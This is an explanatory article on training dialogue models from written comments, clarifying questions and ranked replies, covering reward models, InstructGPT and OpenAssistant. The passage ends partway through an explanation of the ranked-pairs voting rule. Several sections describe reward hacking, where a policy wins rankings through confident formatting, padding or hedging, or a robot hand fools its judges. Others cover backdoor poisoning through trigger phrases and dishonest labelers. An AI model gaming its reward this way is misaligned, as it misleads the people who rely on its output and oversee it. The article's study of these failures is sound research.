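# Free-Text Feedback, Clarifying Questions and Ranked Replies as Training Signals for Dialogue Systems

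## Three kinds of feedback and how they train a model

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, which is trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model that predicts text well may still give fluent but wrong answers or miss what the person wanted, so developers train it further on people's judgments of its replies. OpenAI used the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train its 2022 model InstructGPT. In its usual form, RLHF uses only people's preferences between replies, though people can give much more information than that.

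Suppose a parent types, "Give me a cake recipe for my son's class party," and the chatbot replies with a recipe for walnut cake. The school does not allow nuts, but the parent did not mention this. The reply is therefore no use to this parent, though it might have suited another.

The parent can write a comment: "No nuts at school, and this is far too long." This textual feedback identifies two faults and implies a fix for each, but it doesn't show whether the recipe was otherwise good.

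The chatbot could also have asked a clarifying question before answering: "Does anyone in the class have a food allergy?" The parent's "yes, nuts" would have supplied the missing fact in time to avoid the mistake. A clarifying question is worth asking when the answer improves the reply enough to justify the interruption. Developers can train on the exchange by judging the reply that follows and giving the question part of the credit.

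Or the parent might see four replies side by side: the walnut cake, a short recipe for a sponge, a carrot cake with the oven temperature missing, and a refusal that recommends a bakery. The parent gives a stack ranking, with the sponge first, then the carrot cake, the refusal and the walnut cake. The order shows that the parent liked the walnut cake less than a refusal, but not whether this was because of the nuts or the fourteen steps.

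### From a judgment to a reward

The language model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. At the start, the policy might make the walnut cake reply a hundred times more likely than the sponge reply. Training shifts these probabilities by adjusting the numbers inside the model to increase a quantity called the reward. People cannot score every reply the model produces during training, so developers build a reward model to score replies in their place. It is usually a second language model with its output layer replaced so that it produces a single score instead of a next token.

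Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. People write good replies, and the language model learns to imitate them. Then people compare replies that the model has produced, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. In the last stage the policy writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. That stage has a brake built in. Training maximises

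average reward − τ × (distance between the policy and the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and τ sets how hard the brake bites. It is needed. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that without such a penalty, language models often drift into nonsensical text.

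Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and serves equally well for rating sports teams. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the sponge has a score of 2 and the carrot cake a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that the sponge wins about 73% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the parent's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the parent chooses the sponge and 1.31 if the parent chooses the carrot cake. The correction to the two scores is larger when the loss is larger. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict people's choices.

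Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 73%. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can only show differences between scores, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. If all four replies are bad, the least bad still ranks first.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, for training, developers often convert a ranking into the pairwise comparisons it implies, so a ranking of four replies becomes six comparisons. These comparisons don't record how strongly the evaluator prefers one reply to another. Casper and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator always values one kind of reply at 1. The evaluator values a second kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merit in the rest and counts it as 0. The first kind wins 60% of the comparisons, although the second is worth 4 on average.

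### How much each channel can carry

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A channel with N possible messages can carry at most log2 N bits per message, which limits how much information each form of feedback can provide.

| What the person gives | Possible messages | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two replies | 2 | 1 bit |
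| An answer to a yes-or-no question | 2 | 1 bit |
| A strict order of four replies | 4! = 24 | 4.6 bits |
| A strict order of nine replies | 9! = 362,880 | 18.5 bits |
| A written comment | no fixed number | no fixed limit |

A ranking of four replies carries at most 4.6 bits, rather than one bit for each of its six comparisons, because some comparisons follow from others. If the sponge beats the carrot cake and the carrot cake beats the refusal, the sponge must also beat the refusal. Allowing ties, which the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) treats as optional in rankings, would raise the number of possible orders from 24 to 75 and the maximum to 6.2 bits. The same calculation is much less useful for text. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry up to 156 bits, but nearly all of the possible sequences are gibberish.

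These figures are upper limits, and real feedback falls well short of them. A choice carries a full bit only if nobody could have predicted it. When the reward model already gives the sponge a 95% chance of winning, the result conveys 0.29 bits on average. Labeling mistakes can reduce the information even more. If two replies are equally likely to be the better one and the labeler picks correctly three times out of four, the choice conveys about 0.19 bits about which is better. Much of a written comment's capacity goes to spelling, manners and phrasing, which won't help with the next recipe.

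More fundamentally, a count of bits ignores what the bits are about. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a puzzle whose solution is a chain of L steps, with S possibilities for each step. The puzzle's measured difficulty grows as S to the power L if the learner is told only whether the whole chain is right. It grows as S × L if the feedback names the first wrong step, and as L if the feedback corrects that step. Showing the entire solution makes the difficulty constant. For ten possibilities and five steps, that is roughly 100,000, 50, 5 and 1. A learner can therefore gain as much from a few well-chosen words as from a very large number of scores. Random text, however long, makes the measure infinite, and the learner makes no progress. The analysis also assumes that the learner can check its guesses against what the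 feedback means and that the feedback is not systematically misleading. A hurried human comment may not meet either condition.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe text feedback as richer than a score and cheaper to collect than a full demonstration. But more text does not always teach a model more. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared training a model on step-by-step critiques of its own reasoning with training it on a complete reference solution. Training on critiques scored 5.27 percentage points higher than training on reference solutions, and 16.11 points higher than training with a plain right-or-wrong reward. A reference solution differs from the model's attempt in wording and approach throughout, so it pushes the model to change even the steps it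 got right. The critiques came from another language model, and people may be less methodical.

Feedback that carries little information can still train a model well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, tries to explain why training on a success-or-failure reward can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, even though the reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Having the model imitate its own successful attempts works less well, despite providing a signal on every token. The essay proposes that the single bit concerns exactly what developers care about, while most of the bits in a transcript concern incidental wording. This seems plausible to the extent that the reward is accurate, but the essay assumes a perfectly specified reward, which can't be taken for granted with human feedback.

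### Four routes from text to training

Developers can turn a ranking into a reward almost mechanically, but they have to choose among several ways to use a comment. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges these methods by how much of the language they keep for training, from whole critiques down to a single score.

The most compressed option is to turn the text into a score. A grader reads "No nuts at school, and this is far too long" and gives the walnut cake, say, 2 out of 10, or a reward model learns from many comments to score new replies on its own. The second method works even if nobody supplies numbers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model learned as much from an expert grader's comments alone as from the comments, deliberations and scores together. Either way, the scores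 are then used for ordinary reinforcement learning. Reducing text to a score loses detail. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, observe that a correct but redundant reply and a compact one full of typos may both score 0.8, after which training cannot distinguish them.

Developers can instead train the model to imitate a corrected reply. The model first rewrites the recipe using the comment, and training then raises the probability that it produces this rewrite when given only the parent's original request. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) uses this method and adds a step to select the rewrite that incorporates the most feedback.

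Luo and colleagues condition the model on the comment. They train it on good and bad replies, each paired with the comment it received, so the model learns which kinds of reply go with which kinds of comment. In use, someone puts a favourable comment, such as "short, clear, free of nuts", before the request, and the model produces a reply that fits. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model this responsive to comments may learn to follow a critique even when it is wrong.

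The remaining route is to compare the model's behaviour with and without the comment. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let the model write its reply, add the feedback to the prompt, and recompute how probable each token of the old reply would now be. The training signal for a token is

log P(token, given request and comment) − log P(token, given request alone).

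Self-distillation trains a model to match, without seeing a user's comment, the predictions it makes when it can see the comment. If the comment cuts the probability of "walnuts" from 0.30 to 0.03, the signal at that token is −2.3 and training pushes its probability down, while the probability of "flour" hardly changes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the follow-up messages that users write in ordinary chats. In the paper's example, a user requests a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then comments, "Don't include n." The model's predictions with and without the comment differ at only a few tokens, around the mistake. The method only works if the model can interpret the comment, and Hübotter and colleagues found larger gains with larger models, as one would expect.

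### Gaming and honest error

Imagine that after some weeks of training, the chatbot answers every party request with a confident, well-formatted recipe. Parents rank these recipes first, but the cakes collapse in the oven. The reward has gone up without the benefit it was meant to measure, a problem usually called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to the gap between what people want and the compressed proxy that the policy optimises. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so this can happen without the model planning it. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand being trained to grasp an object. Its human judges saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it.

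*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies labelers who misreport their preferences to pull the final policy towards their own goals. This can work because of how the rankings are combined. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model orders replies just as the Borda count does. With four candidates, this voting rule gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. Suppose two labelers rank the carrot cake first, the sponge second, the refusal third and the walnut cake last, while a third labeler prefers the sponge to the carrot cake but otherwise agrees. Honest rankings give the carrot cake 8 points and the sponge 7. If the third labeler dishonestly puts the carrot cake last, it drops to 6 points and the sponge wins.

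In poisoning, a hostile annotator deliberately gives false feedback to change what the model learns. Casper and colleagues describe an annotator who prefers harmful replies whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, so that the finished model misbehaves when it sees that phrase. In 2023 they considered it unclear how feasible this was for RLHF, though similar attacks had already worked on models trained to follow instructions.

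Most bad feedback probably comes from people who get tired, skim, or lack the knowledge to judge. In one study cited in a survey by Casper and colleagues, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The same survey reports agreement rates of 63% to 77%, both among annotators and between annotators and researchers. Some of the disagreement must come from people wanting different things rather than from mistakes, but standard reward modelling treats all disagreement as noise around one shared opinion.

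These cases can look identical in the data, but they need different remedies. A walnut cake may be ranked first because the chatbot buried the nuts at the end of a long ingredient list, because the labeler had an agenda, or because the labeler stopped reading at step three. Adding labelers averages out careless slips if the slips are independent, and it dilutes the influence of a lone saboteur, but it doesn't help when every labeler overlooks the same fault. That kind of honest error is the one a policy can learn to exploit, as the robotic hand did.

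## InstructGPT: labelers rank four to nine replies

In early 2022 OpenAI's main language model, GPT-3, was good at continuing text but much worse at following instructions. When someone asked in French for a story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI retrained GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story. Both models are long out of date, but developers still train reward models with the same basic loss function, and the paper is unusually detailed about what the labelers saw and did.

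### The labeling task

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. It selected them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a trial task, so the researchers' tastes helped shape the data. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, and the labelers wrote the rest. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model.

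A labeler first rated each reply on its own from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. The labeler then saw all the replies to the prompt together on a second screen and ranked them. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between replies of similar quality.

The contractors prioritized helpfulness when they labeled training data, but OpenAI told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one labelers later applied to the finished policy. The evaluation instructions also counted a request for clarification as helpful if the prompt was too confusing.

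Labelers ranked K replies to each prompt, with K between four and nine. OpenAI chose rankings to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K replies implies K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 36 for nine replies. A labeler who made those 36 comparisons separately would have to read each reply eight times.

### Six pairs, one loss

The reward model gives each reply a score r. For one ranking, the training loss is

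loss = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × sum over all pairs of log σ(r_winner − r_loser),

where σ turns the score difference into the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-ranked reply wins. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a ranking of nine replies from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

The parent in the first section ranked the sponge first, followed by the carrot cake, the refusal and the walnut cake. Suppose the reward model already scores these replies 2, 1, 0 and −1, respectively.

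| Pair (winner first) | Score difference | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, carrot cake | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Carrot cake, refusal | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Refusal, walnut cake | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Sponge, refusal | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| Carrot cake, walnut cake | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| Sponge, walnut cake | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

The mean is about 0.207. A reward model that scored all four replies equally would have a loss of 0.693. If the parent had ranked them in reverse order, the loss would be 1.874.

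OpenAI first tried training on such pairs by shuffling the comparisons from all the rankings into one large dataset. A single pass over that dataset made the reward model overfit, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training replies that did not carry over to new ones. This happened because each reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so after shuffling it could contribute to eight separate updates of the model. One pass over the pairs was therefore more like eight passes over the replies, and this reward model tended to overfit after a single pass over them.

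To stop the overfitting, Ouyang and colleagues treated all of a prompt's comparisons as a single batch element, so that they contribute to one update. They report that this worked and much improved accuracy on validation data. It also saved computation, because the model scores each of the nine replies once and reuses the scores in all 36 comparisons, whereas shuffled pairs would each need their own run. A batch held 64 prompts and therefore up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons.

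Batches often held fewer pairs because OpenAI dropped ties, even though it had encouraged labelers to mark them. If the parent ties the refusal with the walnut cake, five of the six pairs remain, and no term in the loss pulls those two scores together. OpenAI could have kept this information by training the model to predict that each reply in a tied pair had a 50% chance of winning.

### Scoring the whole order at once

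The pairwise loss treats the six comparisons as six separate events, although the parent made only one ranking. The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, gives a probability to the entire order. It assumes that the labeler picks the best of the four replies, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two, and that a reply's chance of selection at each step is proportional to exp(score). For the same scores,

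P(order) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹) × e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹)
= 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.313.

A random guess among the 24 possible orders would be right with probability 0.042. Multiplying the six pairwise probabilities in the table gives 0.289. This is lower than 0.313 because treating the pairs as independent assigns some probability to contradictory results. Of the 64 ways that six comparisons can come out, 40 contain a cycle, such as the sponge beating the carrot cake, the carrot cake beating the refusal and the refusal beating the sponge. With only two replies, the two models are identical.

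*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tests whether it matters in practice if rankings are kept whole or split into pairs. It cites theoretical work that favours whole rankings when data are plentiful, and experiments in which splitting them into pairs did better. In its own test, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, ranked three, four or five snapshots by how far the task had progressed. The researchers then trained reward models on such rankings in both forms, repeating each setting five times.

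Training on pairs gave a higher average success rate than training on whole rankings in six of the nine matched comparisons, and a lower one in the other three. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Before correction, only the button task with five images showed a significant difference, with 26% success for whole rankings and 7% for pairs (p = 0.045 before correction, 0.405 after). Five runs per setting could easily miss a moderate effect, and a model's rankings of robot images are a poor proxy for people's rankings of chat replies. But the experiment gives no reason to think OpenAI lost much by using pairs.

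### Results

The contractors who supplied training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To test how well a reward model could predict such judgments, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, then trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating the groups. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% by those in the held-out group. The small drop suggests that the models had learned something more general than the habits of particular contractors, though the same company had selected and instructed all of them.

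Disagreement between labelers limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. If labelers are interchangeable and any two of them agree 72.6% of the time, even a model that always predicted the majority view would match a single labeler's choice at most about 84% of the time. An accuracy near 70% therefore left room for improvement, but less than if 100% were achievable.

In the best-known result, labelers preferred replies from the finished 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

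OpenAI changed several things between the two models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the rankings. It also trained the model to imitate replies that labelers had written, and it mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text to limit losses on other tasks. Imitation and reinforcement learning each brought gains, and so did just putting good examples in GPT-3's prompt. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with such a prompt in 71% of comparisons.

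A more informative comparison is with the model trained only to imitate written replies, against which Ouyang and colleagues give InstructGPT a win rate of 73.4%. This comparison removes the contribution of the demonstrations, but it still measures the combined effect of the rankings and the reinforcement learning that used them. To isolate the effect of ranking, OpenAI would have had to spend the same amount of labeling time on separate pairs, or on ratings alone, and train another model on those labels. The paper reports no such experiment.

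### What an order leaves out

Suppose two parents rank the four recipe replies in the same order. The first thinks the sponge and the carrot cake are good and the other two replies useless. The second has a child with a severe allergy and thinks anything is fine except the walnut cake. If they rated each reply separately and broke the ties afterwards, their ratings might be 6, 5, 1, 1 and 7, 6, 6, 1. Their rankings produce the same six pairs and the same loss.

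A reward model can recover some of this lost information when many people judge similar replies, because a 95% majority implies a larger gap between replies than a 55% majority. OpenAI had little data of this kind because, to save money, it had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. The model had to estimate the size of a gap from how people judged replies to other prompts.

Response times might help show how strong a preference is, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model to predict larger score differences for faster choices. Some labelers are quicker than others, so it compares response times only within similar groups, for example among one person's choices. In tests with artificial data and simulated response times, *ResponseRank* matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry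 model while using 61% to 83% as much data. Real response times are much noisier, because labelers also pause to read long replies or answer the phone.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the best reply is good, since one reply can rank first even when all four are bad. After training the reward model, OpenAI shifted its scores so that the replies written by its labelers averaged zero. This gives the scale a reference point, but it adds the same constant to every score and can't show that all the replies to a particular prompt were bad.

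The 1-to-7 ratings from the first screen contain some of the missing information, but the reward-model loss does not use them. Ratings and rankings are awkward to combine because they often conflict. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate replies from a small language model one at a time, and separately asked people to choose between pairs of the same replies, with "equal" as an option. The two methods agreed in only about 41% of 500 comparisons. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the figure was 42%.

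The ratings and choices agreed in 41% of the comparisons. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. They named opposite winners in only 14%. When both named a winner, they agreed about two times in three, which is close to the 63% agreement that the researchers measured between one person's choices and the majority choice of three others. Much of the conflict may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people, along with differences in how readily each method produces ties. Even so, 41% is not much higher than the 33% or so expected by chance, given how often each verdict occurred.

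Part of the conflict seems to come from the task itself. In one of the paper's examples, people who compared two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but people who rated the replies separately penalised the denser one for its density and for straying from the instructions.

The feedback format can also affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 replies. When people judged the results by pairwise choice, the choice-trained model raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the ratings-trained model. InstructGPT's 85% also comes from preference judgments,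 so it may be partly due to OpenAI training and testing the model with the same kind of feedback.

Rankings capture differences between replies that a coarse rating scale hides. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of replies that had received equal helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale. When annotators saw both replies, they still showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of these pairs.

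### Ways to win a ranking

OpenAI asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed unknown factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues count such over-hedging among the model's simple mistakes and suspect that their instructions were partly responsible. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge, so labelers may have favoured replies that hedged, which the reward model then learned to favour too.

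They did not test this suspicion, but it is plausible. When labelers compare two answers on an unfamiliar subject, they can catch a specific claim that is wrong more easily than they can fault a reply that commits to nothing. The policy can therefore benefit from sounding uncertain even when it isn't.

Later evidence on vague replies indirectly supports OpenAI's suspicion. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the judgments of four reward models with the majority view of three people. For vagueness and for jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers suggest that vague statements escape criticism in training data because they are hard to prove false. The support is only indirect because making many broad claims is a different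 fault from refusing to commit to an answer.

A policy can win comparisons by adding formatting, which is easier than improving the content. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and highly ranked reward models all favoured replies with lists, links, bold text and emojis. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a numbered recipe is easier to follow. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two replies had a list. In the controlled tests, preference models favoured the list version 89.5% of the time. People mostly agreed with the models in those tests, so error doesn't fully explain the higher figure.

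Even a mild and accurate preference can have a large effect once a policy trains on it. Suppose that lists win 65.5% of comparisons and the replies are otherwise equal. Under Bradley–Terry, a list is then worth log(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 points of reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that best balances reward against distance from the starting model:

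new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / τ).

If τ is 0.2, an extra 0.64 points multiplies the odds of writing a list by exp(3.2), or about 25. A model that used lists in 20% of its replies would then use them in 86%, although people would have preferred no list in about a third of cases. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, but the calculation shows how a policy can turn a two-to-one preference into something close to a rule, even if the labelers and the reward model make no mistakes.

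Small errors in the data can have similar effects. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added a few pairs of replies that differed only in format to a clean dataset and falsely labeled the formatted version as better. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the training data and pairs with lists 1.4%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on this data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Clean comparisons rarely differ only in formatting, so they do little to counteract a few examples that do, which would also help anyone trying to poison the data.

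Length is the longest-documented way for a reply to win. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on real votes from Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. They kept only cases in which people had preferred the shorter reply and it had no more formatting than the other. The reward models agreed with the voters in 33% of these cases on average, ranging from 20% to 51% by model. The test deliberately uses hard cases, so it doesn't measure how often reward models fail in general, but it does show that they usually favor style when it conflicts with human preference.

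The same researchers then edited the reward models without retraining them. A reward model's last step multiplies its internal representation of a reply by a list of weights. The researchers found the direction in that representation that varies with length and reduced the weights along it. They did the same for other features, such as confidence. Average agreement on the Arena cases rose by 18 percentage points, and policies trained with an edited reward model wrote less padding, while the judged quality of their replies stayed about the same.

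Longer replies don't always have an advantage. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. An older model picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. Several newer models showed the opposite pattern, and one scored 81.2% when the correct solution was concise but only 56.2% when it was wordy. Perhaps their developers had overcorrected for the older problem. People don't always prefer longer replies either. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the replies people chose and those they rejected, although the replies in that study were all fairly short.

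Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model, with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its replies became shorter but also sounded more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. One plausible explanation is that qualifications take up space, so a model penalized for length drops them first, which would be the opposite of InstructGPT's hedging problem.

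Developers can easily miss such a shift because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies. Its scores may look fine there, but the policy then writes replies that the test set doesn't contain. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases of this kind and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift from one bias to another. They recommend training policies on the corrected reward and measuring several features of their replies, including length, confidence and flattery.

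### How developers collect preferences now

Published accounts since InstructGPT mostly describe labelers comparing two replies, which Kaufmann and colleagues call typical of standard RLHF. Katkuri and colleagues suggest this is partly because people struggle to rank several replies when the differences are subtle. Longer replies are probably another reason, since few people could hold nine detailed answers in mind at once.

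Leading developers publish little about the screens their labelers use. One of the fuller accounts comes from the chip company NVIDIA, where Wang and colleagues built a dataset for training reward models. Annotators from Scale AI rated each of two replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They then decided whether one reply was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote a justification. NVIDIA followed earlier work at Anthropic and Meta in not allowing ties, because it wanted annotators to look harder for differences. Annotators could also mark both replies as invalid, since a ranking alone would not show that both were unacceptable.

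Three to five people labeled each of NVIDIA's pairs, whereas most of OpenAI's pairs had one labeler each. NVIDIA averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair and discarded pairs on which these still differed widely or averaged to roughly no preference. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that increase is automatic because the filtering removes disagreements. These include sincere differences of opinion as well as careless labels.

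NVIDIA multiplied the loss for each pair of replies by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference, so a pair with a much better reply counts as if it appeared three times in the data. On RewardBench, which tests how often reward models pick the better of two replies, a reward model trained this way scored 92.7, compared with 91.5 for the ordinary loss. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Training that model further on the weighted preferences raised its score to 93.7, so using ratings and preferences together worked better than using either alone.

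In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that comparisons might not be the most efficient signal, and that labelers could instead edit replies or write critiques of them. NVIDIA's written justifications allowed a small test of whether such text helps a reward model. A model trained to write a justification before naming the better reply scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better reply scored 90.0.

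## OpenAssistant: merging the rankings of many volunteers

OpenAI chose and paid the people who ranked replies for InstructGPT, and usually had only one of them label each comparison. The OpenAssistant project, which released its data in 2023, relied on volunteers who joined through a website. It could not assume that any one volunteer would be careful, so it had several people rank the same replies. It then needed a rule for combining conflicting rankings.

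*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. The project aimed to give other researchers the kind of data that a few large companies kept to themselves. Volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations, including nearly all the "assistant" replies. They started 66,497 conversations and finished 10,968. Most of the others contain only the opening prompt.

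### Tasks, points and trolls

The website split the work into small tasks, so little was lost when a volunteer quit. A volunteer might write an opening prompt, reply as the user or the assistant, label a message for quality, or rank replies. People could choose a type of task or take a random one, and the site offered more of whatever was in short supply. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the site used a lottery to choose which ones would become conversations.

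Volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards. Much of the credit for an assistant reply came later, if other volunteers ranked it highly. This rewarded careful writers, but it also gave everyone a reason to write whatever other volunteers tended to like. A progress bar under the text box encouraged longer replies, but under the guidelines, rankers were to ignore length and put accuracy and helpfulness first. They were to place an honest "I don't know" below a correct answer but above a wrong one. They could also mark all the replies as factually incorrect.

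The site automatically removed messages that several people flagged as spam, and moderators could delete everything a user had written. Moderators used a leaderboard called the Trollboard to find users worth checking. It ranked people by the reports, down-votes and negative labels they had received. Some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The project banned those it caught and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", though Kilcher and colleagues accept that some of this text will have gone undetected.

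These checks mostly catch bad messages. Someone who wrote nothing offensive but ranked replies without reading them would have been much harder to spot. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people replies from two models, one known to be better, and giving less weight to those who don't tend to prefer the better model. This would also give less weight to people who read the replies carefully but have unusual tastes.

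A few very active volunteers supplied a significant proportion of the data. Merging rankings does little to limit their influence, because each ranking of a set of replies counts as one vote, so a person who ranks a thousand sets influences a thousand results. The volunteers were also a narrow group. Among 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26.

### Modest gains from reinforcement learning

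OpenAssistant trained its reward models on the merged rankings, with the same pairwise loss as InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues tested these reward models on held-out pairs but give no accuracy figure. They also compare two chatbots built on Meta's language model LLaMA, one trained only to imitate the volunteers' replies and the other also trained with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
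|---|---|---|---|
| Language-understanding tasks, average | 68.03 | 68.51 | not given |
| Elo rating, with language models as judges | 979 | 1068 | 1110 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a lead of 89 points means an expected score of about 63%. That is a real improvement, but scores on the other tests either hardly improved or fell. OpenAI had reported larger and more consistent gains from the same step.

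Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from who wrote the ranked replies. OpenAI's labelers ranked replies from the model, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores a language model's replies, but if it learned from human writing, it was trained on few examples of the mistakes language models typically make. The explanation is plausible, but they had not tested it when the paper came out.

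Rankings can also be useful without a reward model. The project trained another model, Falcon-40B, to imitate only the top-ranked conversations, and model judges gave it an Elo rating of 1192, above ChatGPT's. But it scored only 0.26 on OpenAI Evals and 0.09 on HumanEval, so the judges may have been responding largely to style.

### Ranked pairs, step by step

Suppose nine volunteers rank three replies.

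| Volunteers | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Reply A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The three results form a Condorcet cycle, even though each volunteer's own ranking is consistent. Any overall ranking must therefore contradict at least one majority.

OpenAssistant used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. It works through the majorities from strongest to weakest:

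1. B over C is the strongest, at 7 to 2, so the rule locks it in.
2. A over B comes next, at 6 to 3. It is compatible with B over C, so the rule locks it in too. A now stands above B and B above C, which puts A above C.
3. C over A is the weakest, at 5 to 4. Locking it in would complete the circle, so the rule skips it.

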